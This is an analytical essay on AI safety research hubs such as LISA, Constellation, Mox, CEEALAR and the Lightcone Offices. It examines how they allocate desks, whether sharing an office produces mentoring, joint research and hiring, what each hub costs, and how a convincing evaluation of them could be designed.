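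According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Open Philanthropy paid for its staff to use the office at Constellation. The money went to Redwood Research, which ran Constellation at the time.

Charging for desks is hardest on the people who most need a shared office. A dedicated desk at Mox costs $10,200 a year on a three-month plan. An employee whose organisation rents the desk pays none of this personally. The independent researcher who expected to earn about $90,000 would spend 11% of that on the desk, and somebody living on savings might not be able to afford it.

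A grant can cover the cost, but then the funder decides who gets the desk. Funding was one of the signs of good standing that Pace had come to distrust, so even an office that charges everybody may end up choosing people by reputation. This is probably the best argument against relying on price alone.

LISA tries to avoid this by adjusting what long-term members pay to their circumstances. Fox and colleagues also encouraged people to get in touch if they couldn't pay, because they never wanted money to keep anybody from leading AI safety research. In principle, LISA can decide whether somebody's work is good enough before asking what they can afford. This is much better than turning away a good researcher for being poor. But it may be hard to keep the two decisions separate when the rent is due and two equally good people want the last desk. Some applicants will also be too embarrassed to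 ask for a reduction. A published price scale would help with both problems, and CEEALAR at least publishes the range of what it charges.

Free short visits ration desks by limiting how long each person stays. The operator still chooses who may visit, but can take more chances on people. A desk set aside for four-week visits can serve 13 people a year, and because everyone has to leave after four weeks, leaving doesn't reflect badly on anyone. FAR Labs planned to pay for visitors out of grants and for everyday costs out of members' fees, so that members wouldn't subsidize visitors. The drawback is that visitors still need somewhere to work afterwards.

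Constellation's visiting fellowships are longer and much more generous, since they also cover travel and housing. Fellows can take part for up to six months in any two years, and Constellation generally expects them to be in the office at least three days a week. It doesn't pay a stipend, though it may arrange a paid residency or help find funding for people who couldn't otherwise come. More than 100 researchers visited for three months or longer in 2024. For an outsider who gets a place, this is far better than a cheap desk in Berkeley, where rent would cost much more than the desk. But six months is a long time to support somebody, so Constellation has to choose more carefully than an office offering a few free weeks.

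Mox lets people from partner organisations use the building free twice a month, with the same access to desks, meeting rooms and members' events as anyone who pays. It decides whether it admires the organisation but doesn't judge each visitor, so someone who started last week gets the same access as the director.

By early 2026 the scheme had 144 participants from 19 organisations, including FAR.AI and Redwood Research. Even if all of them used both their days every month, Mox would have only about ten extra people a day, in a building with room for more than 300 desks, so the scheme must cost very little. It is especially useful for people who work in Berkeley and only sometimes need to be in San Francisco.

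It does admit people based on their employer, as Lightcone often did. This matters much less when guests get only two days a month, although Mox also speeds up their applications for full membership. It mainly leaves out independent researchers, who have no organisation that could become a partner. Mox invites anyone in AI safety who is visiting from out of town to get in touch, and even its cheapest membership comes with two guest passes a week. Independent researchers who live in San Francisco can therefore often get in free if they have a friend at Mox, but otherwise they have to apply and pay.

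## Whether working side by side produces mentoring and joint research

Choosing members carefully is only worth the trouble if they do something for each other once they are inside. Operators tend to promise "collaboration" as if it were one thing, but a hub could manage some parts of it and not others:

- Members meet and talk to people they wouldn't otherwise have talked to.
- They give each other useful help or criticism.
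- Some of them start research together.
- They hire each other, or recommend each other to people who are hiring.

An office could be excellent for lunchtime advice and for finding jobs, and still produce hardly any joint papers.

Most of the first-hand evidence comes from 16 testimonials that LISA collected in its first few months. Five are from member organisations and programmes, seven from individual researchers and four from visitors. LISA used them in a funding appeal, under the line "Researchers like it at LISA". Four of the five people who wrote on behalf of organisations also sat on LISA's advisory board and, according to Fox and colleagues, had contributed significantly to founding LISA. Callum McDougall wrote two of the testimonials, one for ARENA and one for himself, and a researcher called Hoagy Cunningham appears in three.

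These people had good reasons to speak well of LISA, but several of them describe particular events, which is more useful than general praise. LISA published no accounts from people who spent six months there and got little out of it.

### Meeting and talking

Moving people into an open office can reduce how much they talk face to face. *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) studied two large companies that replaced cubicles with open rows of desks, hoping that staff would talk more. Employees wore badges with microphones and infrared sensors, which registered a conversation when two people faced each other within ten metres and took turns speaking. At the first company, 52 people went from about 5.8 hours of face-to-face contact a day to 1.7, and sent each other 56% more emails. At the second, face-to-face contact among 100 people fell by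 about 70%.

Neither company had a comparison group that stayed in its cubicles, so something else may have changed at the same time. This is unlikely to have happened at both companies, but two is a small sample. PBS's *Here's proof that open office layouts don't work* also cautions that the particular style of open office may have caused the drop.

The study compares two kinds of office, so it isn't evidence against having an office. The employees already had colleagues to talk to, whereas an independent researcher at home may go all day without a conversation. Cunningham had been working in the British Library, where he got things done but hardly spoke to anyone. Almost any shared office would be an improvement for somebody in his position.

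This evidence is more relevant to how an operator lays out the building. People at open desks may keep quiet because everyone can hear them, and talk elsewhere instead. The second company's figures also suggest that sitting close together matters much less than having work in common. Over eight weeks, two people on the same team talked to each other for about 41 minutes more than two people on different teams. Moving their desks ten metres further apart reduced their conversation by less than a minute.

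Most members of a hub are not on the same team, so they don't have shared work to talk about. Talks and meals can give them another reason to speak to each other. Sohaib Imran, a Lancaster University researcher who worked from LISA, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* that talks every Tuesday and Thursday lunchtime gave him things to think about and a friendly setting in which to approach senior researchers. LISA also hosts discussion groups and lightning talks. These events take little effort to organise, but they help shy newcomers, who find it easier to ask someone about a talk than to interrupt a stranger at a desk.

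### Help and criticism

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) is the best study of whether neighbours learn from each other. It covers 251 start-ups over 30 months in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States, a setting quite like a hub. The building's managers assigned offices from a waiting list as space became free, so the start-ups had little control over who was next door. This matters because friends who choose to sit together would probably share ideas anyway.

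The researchers tracked the software behind each start-up's website and noted when one adopted a tool that another was already using. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this if the other was within 20 metres. Beyond that distance, two start-ups on the same floor influenced each other no more than if they had been on different floors. The effect was stronger where there were many competing tools and disappeared where there were few. This fits with people asking their neighbours for advice, which is most useful when the choice is confusing.

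Kitchens and other common areas helped start-ups learn from each other. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart were over four percentage points more likely to copy each other if a common area lay between them, but no more likely to do so without one. The building also held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and neighbours were more likely than others to attend the same lunches. The start-ups that learned most from each other socialised but were otherwise dissimilar.

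Even so, the average pair of start-ups on the same floor overlapped at only 0.27 lunches in a year, so weekly lunches for the whole building can still leave most people there not knowing each other.

These results apply only partly to research, because choosing an analytics tool is much simpler than judging a research idea. They apply best to practical help, such as installing PyTorch, the example LISA's founders gave. They also suggest that Constellation can't rely on proximity alone to connect people across seven floors, whereas the 40 or so members of FAR Labs may meet without much planning.

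LISA's testimonials include several examples of more demanding help. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR AI, says in *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he was studying a paper for follow-up work and could question one of its authors, Arthur Conmy, directly when he visited. He also had useful conversations with Cunningham about autoencoders, a tool for studying neural networks. Miller could have emailed both, but a busy author may take a week to reply, and people often think of their best question halfway through a conversation.

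BlueDot Impact needed extra teaching staff at the last minute for workshops with the British government and found them in the office. Its staff also thought conversations with researchers had improved the reasoning behind their courses. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS, was pleased with the questions LISA's members asked when his scholars presented their work.

This is the most believable part of the case for hubs. It only requires somebody in the building who knows the answer and can spare 20 minutes, and there is no reason to think BlueDot invented its teachers. But none of the testimonials describes criticism that made somebody abandon a project. Such criticism might be the most valuable kind, and members may be reluctant to offer it to somebody they will see every day for the next year.

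### Starting research together

Evidence of joint research is weaker. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that being at LISA had led to "multiple research collaborations", but he didn't name the partners or the papers. Sleight reported that, to his knowledge, several scholars in the fourth MATS extension, the programme's follow-on phase, had decided to work with LISA members they hadn't previously worked closely with. Those decisions don't show that any research was finished. An anonymous MATS scholar did finish a paper with several other LISA members and started a larger project with them. The paper was accepted at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

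Cunningham's story is the most detailed. In April 2023 he was working alone on his first research grant when he joined the office in Moorgate, London, that MATS was using before LISA opened. People there were discussing superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons. He thought about the problem on his own and with a colleague, then emailed his ideas to a researcher called Beren. Beren pointed him to Lee Sharkey, who had already made good progress in the same direction but had no time to continue.

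Cunningham took over the project, and Sharkey became his mentor through MATS. By the end of the summer they had a paper on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. Cunningham describes the paper as the first on the subject. He later got a job offer from Anthropic, where the method had become a core part of one team's research.

He thought it very unlikely that he would have reached this position without the office, and he may be right. But he found his mentor by email, and MATS gave Sharkey a formal reason to supervise him. The office helped by getting him interested in the right problem and teaching him enough to write a good email about it. That was valuable, though he might also have discovered the problem through a good reading group.

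LISA's funding appeal lists five papers with authors who worked mainly from its office, including Cunningham's and *Copy Suppression*, by Conmy and McDougall. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who mentored both Conmy and McDougall as MATS scholars, praised their work and thanked LISA for hosting them. Sharing a room may well have improved their paper, but they already had the same mentor. The list shows that good researchers used the office, but not how many of them began working together because of it.

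Ben Pace was much less impressed by what he saw in Berkeley. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he complained that few new projects had come from collaborations, except between people with a long shared history. He also complained that members did little for each other. He allowed some exceptions, but only the shard theory teams are clearly an example of joint research. Alex Mennen's mathematics talks and John Wentworth's exercises were generous and open to others, but they weren't joint projects.

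### What happens when somebody else picks the neighbours

People who share an office usually have a lot in common already, so it is hard to tell whether the office made them collaborate. Two studies avoid this problem because someone other than the scientists being studied decided who would be near whom.

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* describes how Boudreau, Brady and colleagues took over the first stage of a grant competition at Harvard Medical School in early 2012. Applicants for medical imaging research grants had to attend one of three evening events, and every application needed at least two people. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40, where they spent 90 minutes looking at posters of each other's ideas. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so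 that people from different rooms could also find each other.

Among pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening, 0.16% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of pairs who had shared a room for an hour and a half. That is a 75% increase, but it rests on few people. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, roughly eight more than would be expected without any effect. The true effect could plausibly be close to zero or more than a doubling.

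The same figures partly support Pace. About 40 of the pairs had published together before, and six of them (15%) applied together, around 90 times the rate among the other pairs. But the pairs who hadn't published together were so much more numerous that they still made up 46 of the 52 partnerships. Many of them may have known each other anyway, since 32 of the 52 pairs worked at the same hospital.

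A hub with 100 members has 4,950 possible pairs. At the Harvard rates, about eight of those pairs would team up without having shared a room, and about 14 would if they had. An operator could truthfully tell funders about many new collaborations among members, though someone who had hoped for dozens could fairly call them few. The numbers for a real hub could be very different, because its members have months to get to know each other but usually no grant that obliges them to find a partner. That obligation may explain much of the Harvard result. A hub that wanted more joint research could likewise offer small grants open only to pairs of members who had never worked together.

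Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a much longer, unplanned experiment. From 1997, the Jussieu university campus in Paris had to move its laboratories while contractors removed asbestos. The laboratories often moved at short notice and had little say in where they went. Catalini matched their locations to 39,527 publications and compared pairs of laboratories before and after they ended up in the same building.

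Becoming neighbours made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Their joint papers were 1.36 times as likely to be in the most cited quarter of their field, although there were signs of more weak papers too. When the contractors separated laboratories that had been neighbours, how often they collaborated did not clearly fall, but this estimate is imprecise. If the same is true of hubs, a three-month visit might lead to joint work after the visitor has gone home, where the operator wouldn't see it.

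However, no effect appeared for at least two years after a move. The Lightcone Offices were open for only about 19 months, so on the Paris timetable Pace gave up before the first results were due. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because Catalini measured when papers came out, and new projects must have begun well before that. Pace was asking whether projects had begun, which he could observe without waiting for publication. AI safety researchers also work faster than most laboratory scientists. Cunningham, for example, went from new arrival to finished paper in a summer. But 19 months is still a short time in which to conclude that strangers won't become collaborators, and most of the MATS participants Pace met stayed for less than three months.

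While the moves were going on, the laboratories at Jussieu did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on campus. They worked more with their new neighbours, but not enough to make up for the work they stopped doing with laboratories further away. A list of new partnerships would miss this loss. Researchers have limited time, so a new collaborator at LISA may replace an old one in Edinburgh. The loss should be smaller at a hub, because its operator can choose neighbours who suit each other, whereas the Jussieu moves were made to remove asbestos, but no hub seems to have checked.

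The two studies differ on who benefits most. In Paris, the increase came mostly from laboratories that worked on different subjects and read different papers. Laboratories with similar interests presumably knew about each other already. Roche and colleagues found a similar pattern among start-ups. At Harvard, sharing a room made the most difference to people in the same area of medicine. Perhaps two cancer researchers can find a common question in 90 minutes, while a physicist and a biologist need to be neighbours for years.

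If so, a hub of alignment researchers who all read LessWrong may produce some partnerships quickly and then fewer over time, because its members already know each other's work. Larger gains might come from people like the scientists PIBBSS brings in from other fields, if they stay long enough. Visiting programmes usually last a few months, which is probably too short.

### Why LISA and Lightcone look so different

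LISA and Lightcone had more in common than their reputations suggest. LISA hosts many training programmes, which bring in people who are actively looking for collaborators, but Lightcone also had MATS participants and resident organisations, so the programmes may explain less of the difference between the two offices than they first seem to.

LISA's members have more work in common than Lightcone's did. Lightcone hosted a wider mix of longtermists, and somebody organising student groups would have had little to offer a researcher who needed a co-author. LISA also had a regular programme of talks from early on, whereas the Lightcone talks Pace remembered with pleasure were ones that members had chosen to give. At both places, and at Harvard, people seem to have done more for each other when somebody had arranged an occasion, although chance still decides which two people end up talking.

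Fees can reduce the opportunities for mentoring and joint research. The anonymous scholar with the NeurIPS paper complained that LISA's high charges put many people off, which left members with fewer people to meet. Charging for desks can therefore disadvantage the people who pay as well as those who can't.

A good part of the difference may come from the purpose of each account. Pace was explaining why he no longer wanted to run an office, while LISA was asking for money to run one. Pace was also thinking of new projects between people who hadn't known each other for long, which is a much stricter test than Hobbhahn's. LISA might find quite few projects that began between strangers in its office and led to a paper, and Pace might have found more than he expected if he had asked every former member a few years after the closure.

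### Jobs and introductions

The testimonials are most specific about hiring. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that the company's first full-time research employee was a former ARENA participant she first met in the office. Sleight reported that a scholar in the fourth MATS extension had taken a job at one of LISA's member organisations. Neither gives a name, so these could be the same person. McDougall listed Apollo Research and Leap Labs among the employers of people from ARENA's second course, which shared offices with MATS and several alignment organisations.

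McDougall and Cunningham also prepared together for interviews at Anthropic, and both received offers. McDougall was confident that he wouldn't have got his without the office and the people in it. He may be giving the office too much credit, since Anthropic was presumably interested in both men before they started practising.

The studies of Harvard, Paris and the start-ups did not measure hiring, so they offer no stronger evidence than these accounts. The accounts are plausible because a small company takes a large risk with its first employee, and an interviewer has only an hour or two to judge a candidate, whereas Rumbelow could talk to her candidate during the working day. CEEALAR makes a similar argument for short trial stays, except that here the employer observes the person. In a field this small, the two might well have found each other anyway, perhaps a few months later.

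Members also introduce each other to useful contacts. Rumbelow found it far easier to work with the government and other laboratories because members could refer each other personally. An anonymous researcher wrote that LISA had connected them directly to the right people in government. BlueDot was working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and could talk to researchers there.

The drawback is that an employer who meets enough good candidates at lunch may stop advertising jobs properly, which would favour people with a desk at LISA over equally good researchers in places like Glasgow.

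### Advice is not supervision

Operators often use "mentoring" to mean both advice and supervision. When Miller asked Conmy about his paper, Conmy could answer and go back to work, with no duty to find out what Miller did next. A supervisor reads drafts, remembers what the researcher promised last time, notices when nothing has happened for a month, and sometimes has to tell them to give up on an idea. Independent researchers are short of both advice and supervision. Friendly colleagues can give advice, but supervision needs somebody who has agreed to do it and set aside the time.

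LISA planned to offer it, in the fortnightly meetings between its research fellows and the research director. The funding appeal, however, included these fellowships only in the most expensive of three budgets:

| LISA's proposed budget | What it would pay for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff and a minimal office for 120 researchers | $1.22 million |
| Core | The same, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million |
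| Core and fellowships | The same, plus ten research fellows at about $100,000 each | $3.74 million |

LISA's plan was most likely never funded. There seems to be no public record that LISA appointed any fellows or that the meetings took place. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000, about $1.65 million, for general support. If the grant was meant to last a year, it would have covered the basic budget but not the next larger one, though LISA also had income from members and could have raised money elsewhere. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it listed the programmes it housed but no fellowship of its own.

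Meeting each of ten fellows for an hour every two weeks would have taken only 260 hours a year, or about seven weeks of one person's time. Nearly all the money was for the fellows' living expenses and research, so LISA could have offered the same meetings to members who already had grants.

Finding the right supervisor would have been harder. Fox, the research director, was still finishing his doctorate at Oxford when LISA published the appeal. He researched game theory, causality, reinforcement learning and the foundations of agents. He could have asked any member sensible questions about their plans, but a member working on sparse autoencoders would have needed somebody like Sharkey to judge whether their results were good.

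Supervision at LISA comes from visiting programmes such as MATS. Pivotal gives its fellows nine weeks with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, and research managers support their projects. LASR Labs also assigns supervisors. Its work includes three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, and many participants have continued working with their supervisors after leaving.

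These programmes use LISA's desks, but they choose their own mentors and would presumably keep them if they moved to another building. An independent researcher who rents a desk in the same room can listen to the same talks and ask the same people questions at lunch, but none of those people is responsible for reading the researcher's drafts.

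## What residents gained, and at what cost

A hub that produces few joint papers could still be worth the money if the people in it got much more of their own work done. CEEALAR makes the boldest claim of this kind. In its November 2025 appeal, it reported that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been otherwise, that 89% thought CEEALAR more impactful than EA Global, the EA movement's main conference series, and that 66 grantees had stayed so far that year.

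### What a 106% gain might mean

The appeal did not include the questions behind the two percentages, the number of people who answered, or the response rate. This matters because a few enthusiastic people can raise an average a lot. If nine residents each think they got 40% more done in Blackpool, and a tenth, who had been making almost no progress at home, estimates a gain of 700%, the average is 106%.

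Residents asked to estimate their gain as a percentage also have to guess what they would have done elsewhere. A percentage is a reasonable answer for someone who would have continued the same project in a rented room. Someone who would have spent those months in a warehouse job, doing no research, may have gained more than anybody, but they can't give a percentage increase because their baseline is zero.

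The figures presumably come from the end-of-stay survey, which is compulsory, so disappointed residents have to answer as well as happy ones. But residents give their answers to staff they have been living alongside, and some will hope to come back.

Long-stay residents have already had to argue that the hub raised their output. The same staff decide on extensions, and to get a second one a resident has to show output well above what they would have managed elsewhere. Someone who argued this successfully in March is unlikely to write in June that they would have done just as well at home, and may sincerely believe what they argued.

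The comparison with EA Global is less impressive than it sounds. A first stay at CEEALAR can last six weeks and a conference takes a weekend, so most residents could be expected to gain more from their stay. It is more surprising that about one in nine apparently didn't, though some of them may never have been to a conference.

CEEALAR describes its 66 grantees as 36% growth, which implies about 49 the year before. But it had hosted 60 in 2023, so much of the growth was recovery from an earlier drop. Shorter stays also raise the number of grantees. If all 20 places had been full until the appeal came out, the average grantee would have stayed about 14 weeks.

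In a 2024 version of its Manifund fundraising page, CEEALAR wrote that around 80% of guests thought they were significantly more productive than they would have been elsewhere. This can't be compared with the 106%, since it counts people and not the size of their gains. It does suggest that about a fifth of guests noticed no great difference, even though CEEALAR itself was asking.

### Where former guests ended up

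Careers are harder to exaggerate than productivity. In 2023 CEEALAR's operations manager, David, answered a donor who had asked about its success rate, and CEEALAR and colleagues still have his estimates on their page. They concern roughly 200 past guests about whom CEEALAR knew something:

- At least half, or about 100 people, were still working on EA causes. This came from whatever CEEALAR had learned about former guests, with many of whom it had only just got back in touch.
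- At least a third of those 100 had no alternative to CEEALAR, and couldn't otherwise have started or continued this work. David called this an estimate, and gave no method for it.
- Roughly ten were in "high impact roles". His example was an engineer at DeepMind. He also knew of an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI.

When CEEALAR surveyed its alumni that year, 80% of those who replied were working in EA, well above David's "at least half". The survey figure is probably too high, because people who lose interest in EA also stop answering CEEALAR's emails. Some of the gap may also be due to David's caution.

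CEEALAR looks very cheap if the estimates are right. It cost about £5,700 a month to run in late 2019 and £12,500 a month in 2023, so five years would have cost between £340,000 and £750,000, excluding the buildings. If 33 people owed their work on EA causes to CEEALAR, that is £10,000 to £23,000 each. If only one in ten of the 100 had no alternative, rather than one in three, it is £34,000 to £75,000 each. The cost per person depends mostly on the share who had no alternative, which is the figure with the least evidence.

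It also isn't obvious that all ten high-impact roles should count in CEEALAR's favour. Given his view of the leading AI companies, Habryka might count an engineer at DeepMind against it, depending on what the engineer worked on.

### What people say they gained

The most useful individual accounts are specific. In CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, a resident named Alexandra estimates that she gained at least eight productive hours a week because she didn't have to cook, run a household or go out to see people. If she would otherwise have managed 32 productive hours, that is a gain of at least 25%. Another resident, Ouro, doubts they could have got half as much done anywhere else, which is much closer to the 106% figure.

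Other residents benefited more from new opportunities than from extra time. Morgan won a large grant for work on the resilience of food supplies, and heard about it only because everybody else at the hotel was applying. Onicah arrived knowing nothing about EA. A charity incubator had already turned her down, but after six months in Blackpool she applied again and passed every stage of recruitment. One former resident, who now hosts the largest French-language podcast on AI safety, told CEEALAR that without it they might still be editing videos for dubious online business courses.

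CEEALAR also listed what its people had achieved in October 2023. A former resident who had moved from data science into AI safety research won a place on a fellowship, and a physicist making a similar move had a paper accepted at a conference on socially responsible language models. Two residents who had worked in banking and technology got the funding for ML4Good's British project. That is a good month for about 20 people, but CEEALAR was appealing for money at the time and may have chosen a month that was better than usual.

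None of the 11 people quoted on CEEALAR's alumni page says they gained little from their stay, which is unsurprising because former residents choose whether to appear there and CEEALAR chooses what to print. Camille Berger's praise is also unsurprising, since she was donating to the hotel. She wrote on Manifund that a month there was her most productive in a long time, and credited a quiet room and motivated colleagues.

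In a comment on *An incubator & community space in SF*, an early 2026 fundraising page for the San Francisco hub Mox, Joel Becker considered what would have happened to each of his events without Mox. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a hackathon he co-hosted for METR wouldn't have taken place at all. He added that the hackathon hadn't been very helpful, for which he blamed the organisers and not the venue. Becker disclosed that he lives with two of the people who run Mox.

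The member who learned more than three times as fast at the Lightcone Offices was comparing that summer with a time when no other alignment researchers were around. MATS had presumably given this person a mentor and a project as well as a desk, so the office was not the only cause. Newcomers also learn quickly once they can ask questions, but somebody with five years' experience would be unlikely to triple their output by moving to a shared office.

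### What the Lightcone Offices cost

Habryka and Pace put the rent of the Lightcone Offices at $70,000 a month, food and drink at around $35,000, and contractors at about $5,000. They guessed that their team's time was worth another $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. Together these come to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year.

A much-discussed comment on their post put the cost of the offices at $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year. That was almost 60% too high, because the commenter had added the yearly figure for staff time to the monthly figures for everything else.

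The commenter who wanted to support 50 new people in Europe instead relied on the $185,000 figure. They assumed that 30 people used the offices full-time and that each would get a third less done without the offices. On those assumptions, the offices added the work of ten people, a fifth of what the commenter thought the same money would buy in Europe.

The European scheme works out at $3,700 per person per month. The corrected cost of the offices would support 31 people on that scheme, rather than 50, and would still buy about three times as much work as the offices added. The mistake therefore made the gap look larger than it was.

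The result depends much more on how many people used the offices and how much they gained. This table shows how many full-time people's work the offices would have added under different assumptions, to set against the 31 in Europe:

| Full-time users | If each would do a tenth less elsewhere | A third less | Half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 60 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 50 |

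By this comparison, the offices were the better use of money only if they had about 100 full-time users who would each have done at least a third less work without them. A little over 100 people had more or less permanent access, but ES and Vaidehi put the regular population at about 40 in a given week, and some of those must have been part-time. With 30 users, the offices would have been the worse use of money even if nobody would have done any work without them, because each user cost Lightcone about $3,900 a month, slightly more than the commenter wanted to spend on supporting one person in Europe.

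Some of the assumptions favour the European scheme. $3,700 a month is not much for a salary, a home and a desk. CEEALAR's 2024 page put the average cost of supporting an independent researcher at $5,500 a month, based on what EA Funds had paid out. At that rate, the money would support 21 people. Lightcone was also paying about one and a half times the rent it needed to, and a normal lease would have saved it roughly $23,000 a month.

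But losing a third of one's work is a lot for somebody who could rent another desk. The second commenter pointed out that many members could afford to, and Pace had offered to help them keep the rooms they were using.

Pace objected that free money seldom gets people to do anything specific and difficult. He had once hoped that asking people to write good LessWrong posts would be enough of an incentive, but only a few of the MATS participants who tried had written anything great. He guessed that a funder could be far more selective, save much of the money and still get 80% of the value.

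In the same calculation, if only one in three of the 31 people in Europe did work as good as an established researcher's and the rest produced nothing, the European scheme and the offices would each have added about ten people's work. Even one in three may be too high for people with no track record. But Pace's argument depends on the people at the offices having been much better, and he himself complained that a growing share of those in good standing had done no great work. If half of the offices' users also produced nothing useful, the offices would have added five people's work, and the European scheme would again have added more.

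Pace also denied that the two were competing for the same money. He was used to having two multi-billion-dollar funders who couldn't find enough to spend their money on, so paying for an office didn't mean refusing somebody else. This was a fair description of 2022, but one of those funders was FTX. After it collapsed, spending money on lunch in Berkeley was much more likely to mean less for somebody in Europe.

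### What a room in Blackpool costs

CEEALAR's stated budget for 2026 was £270,000 ($355,000), or £13,500 a year (£1,125 a month) for each of 20 places. This pays for a bed, meals and a desk, as well as new programmes and some expansion. In 2018 Colbourn had expected to keep a resident for about £5,700 a year, and in 2023 the cost was still only £625 a month.

The funding gap in the same appeal implies a larger budget of around £367,000, or £18,300 per place. CEEALAR didn't explain the difference.

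Empty rooms also raise the cost per resident. CEEALAR uses 20 residents in its own calculations. If that number represents its 80% occupancy target, the 56% it achieved in 2023–24 meant about 14 residents. With 14 residents, the 2026 budget would come to £19,300 each. But residents pay up to £900 a month towards their keep, so donors don't have to cover the full amount.

The calculation for the Lightcone Offices can also be applied to CEEALAR, but the result depends heavily on a survey that is the weakest part of the evidence. If the survey figure of a 106% productivity gain is right, slightly over half of residents' work in Blackpool is extra, and an additional month of work costs about $2,900, compared with $3,700 in the European scheme and $11,600 at Lightcone. If the typical resident is more like Alexandra, a fifth of the work is extra and an additional month costs $7,400. CEEALAR is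 cheaper than the European scheme per additional month only if residents' productivity rises by more than about two thirds.

For people who would otherwise have done no research, a month of work costs only the $1,500 or so that CEEALAR spends on them. A cheap residence looks best for this group, but Pace's objection is also most serious here, because most of them haven't yet shown what they can do.

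At least one large funder now seems persuaded. In late 2026 Torben, who had taken over CEEALAR's operations that October, reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $885,000 for it. Of this, $239,000 is a pledge to match other donations made by the end of June 2027. The remaining $646,000 would cover almost two years at the 2026 budget, more than the 18 months of funding CEEALAR had hoped for. The roof, now finished, cost £35,264, about £7,000 more than planned, because the builders had to rebuild parts of the walls.

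Most of the people who made those plans have left. The executive director left in June, and two more staff left in September. Torben apologised for posting the news about the roof months late and blamed the handover. The first of CEEALAR's planned follow-ups with former residents would have been due during this turnover.

### The other hubs' money

Mox is unusually open about its finances. In its first year it spent at an annual rate of about $1.2 million, less than the lowest of the three budgets it had originally proposed. It expects to spend $1.5 million in 2026, with 40% going to staff and 30% to rent and utilities. Mox believes its total and per-member costs compare favourably with those of Constellation, Lighthaven and LISA.

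Whether this is true of LISA depends on who is counted, all members or only the people there on a typical day. Mox, for example, has 183 active members but only 50 to 80 people on a typical coworking day. LISA's cheapest proposed budget was for 120 researchers, but it did not specify how often they would come in.

| Hub | Yearly cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | $1.4 million | 30 full-time users (assumed) | $46,500 |
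| CEEALAR, 2026 budget | $355,000 | 20 residents | $17,750 |
| Mox, first year | $1.2 million | 50–80 on a typical day | $15,000–$24,000 |
| Mox, first year | $1.2 million | 183 members | $6,600 |
| LISA, basic budget | $1.22 million | 120 researchers | $10,200 |

Mox therefore looks cheaper than LISA per member but more expensive per person attending, though LISA's figure is proposed rather than actual spending. The Lightcone Offices would also look cheaper if their cost were divided among the roughly 100 people with lasting access, at about $14,000 each. None of these comparisons accounts for the work members did there.

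Donors have given Mox about $800,000 so far, and it has earned about $600,000. It expects to earn $1.4 million in 2026, about 70% of it from memberships and private offices, which would leave a shortfall of only $100,000. That would be a bargain for donors, but the field as a whole might save less than it seems. If a member pays for a desk out of a research grant, the money still comes from an AI safety funder.

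LISA has received larger grants. It received £1,268,000 in March 2025. Open Philanthropy also lists £563,600 for general support, £640,000 over two years for the coworking space and, in a separate entry, $237,000. The four grants total about $3.4 million. By September 2025 LISA had been a registered charity for eight months, but its Charity Commission entry still showed no accounts, so the grants were a better guide to its size than any record of spending.

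FAR Labs has received less money. Good Ventures' records list a grant of $280,000, followed by one of $1.7 million over three years. The larger grant is worth about $567,000 a year, or $14,000 for each of the office's roughly 40 members. That is a lot for an office whose members are supposed to cover its running costs. Some of the money must pay for free visits, and members' fees may not yet cover all the running costs.

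Constellation received the two largest grants, $3 million and $3.2 million, both from Open Philanthropy. It also has by far the most visitors and pays for many fellows' travel and housing, so dividing the grants by the number of people in the building would give a poor estimate of what a desk there costs.

### What a convincing evaluation would need

All the evidence so far comes from people who got a place. A hub could improve on this by also following applicants who didn't. It would record a score for every applicant before making any decisions, then two years later compare those who had only just got in with those who had only just missed out. Both groups would have looked about equally promising at the start, so a large difference between them would probably be due to the hub.

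Small numbers make this difficult. Suppose 30% of rejected applicants are working in AI safety after two years, and a stay at CEEALAR raises this to 45%. An evaluator would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If CEEALAR admits 15 borderline applicants a year, admitting enough people would take more than a decade. If a stay doubles the share to 60%, about 40 people in each group would be enough. CEEALAR could admit that many in just under three years and check their outcomes two years later, so an evaluator should be able to detect an effect as large as the one CEEALAR claims within about five years.

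Drawing lots among the borderline applicants would be fairer still, because staff may turn someone down for reasons the score doesn't reflect. This makes little sense at a hotel with empty rooms, but it would suit Constellation better, since its visiting fellowship takes a new group every quarter. Constellation could draw lots to decide which of two equally good applicants comes in spring and which in autumn, then compare them over the summer, and nobody would lose a place. A comparison lasting a few months could show new projects and extra hours, but it would be too short to show effects on careers.

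CEEALAR could run a more interesting test by offering some applicants the money instead of a room. A funder considering a room in Blackpool could usually give the applicant the same £1,125 a month as a small grant. If people given the cash did as well as people given the room, the company of other residents and the cooked dinners would be adding very little. Colbourn thought a hotel would do better because it makes each pound go further, and the commenter who wanted to pay people in Europe thought nearly the opposite about offices, but neither had any way to check.

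The evaluator would also have to stop relying on residents' opinions of themselves. Researchers from outside the hub could judge the quality of what each applicant had written in the two years, without knowing who had been admitted. This would take time, and they would disagree about unusual work, but unlike residents, they wouldn't be hoping to have a residency extended.

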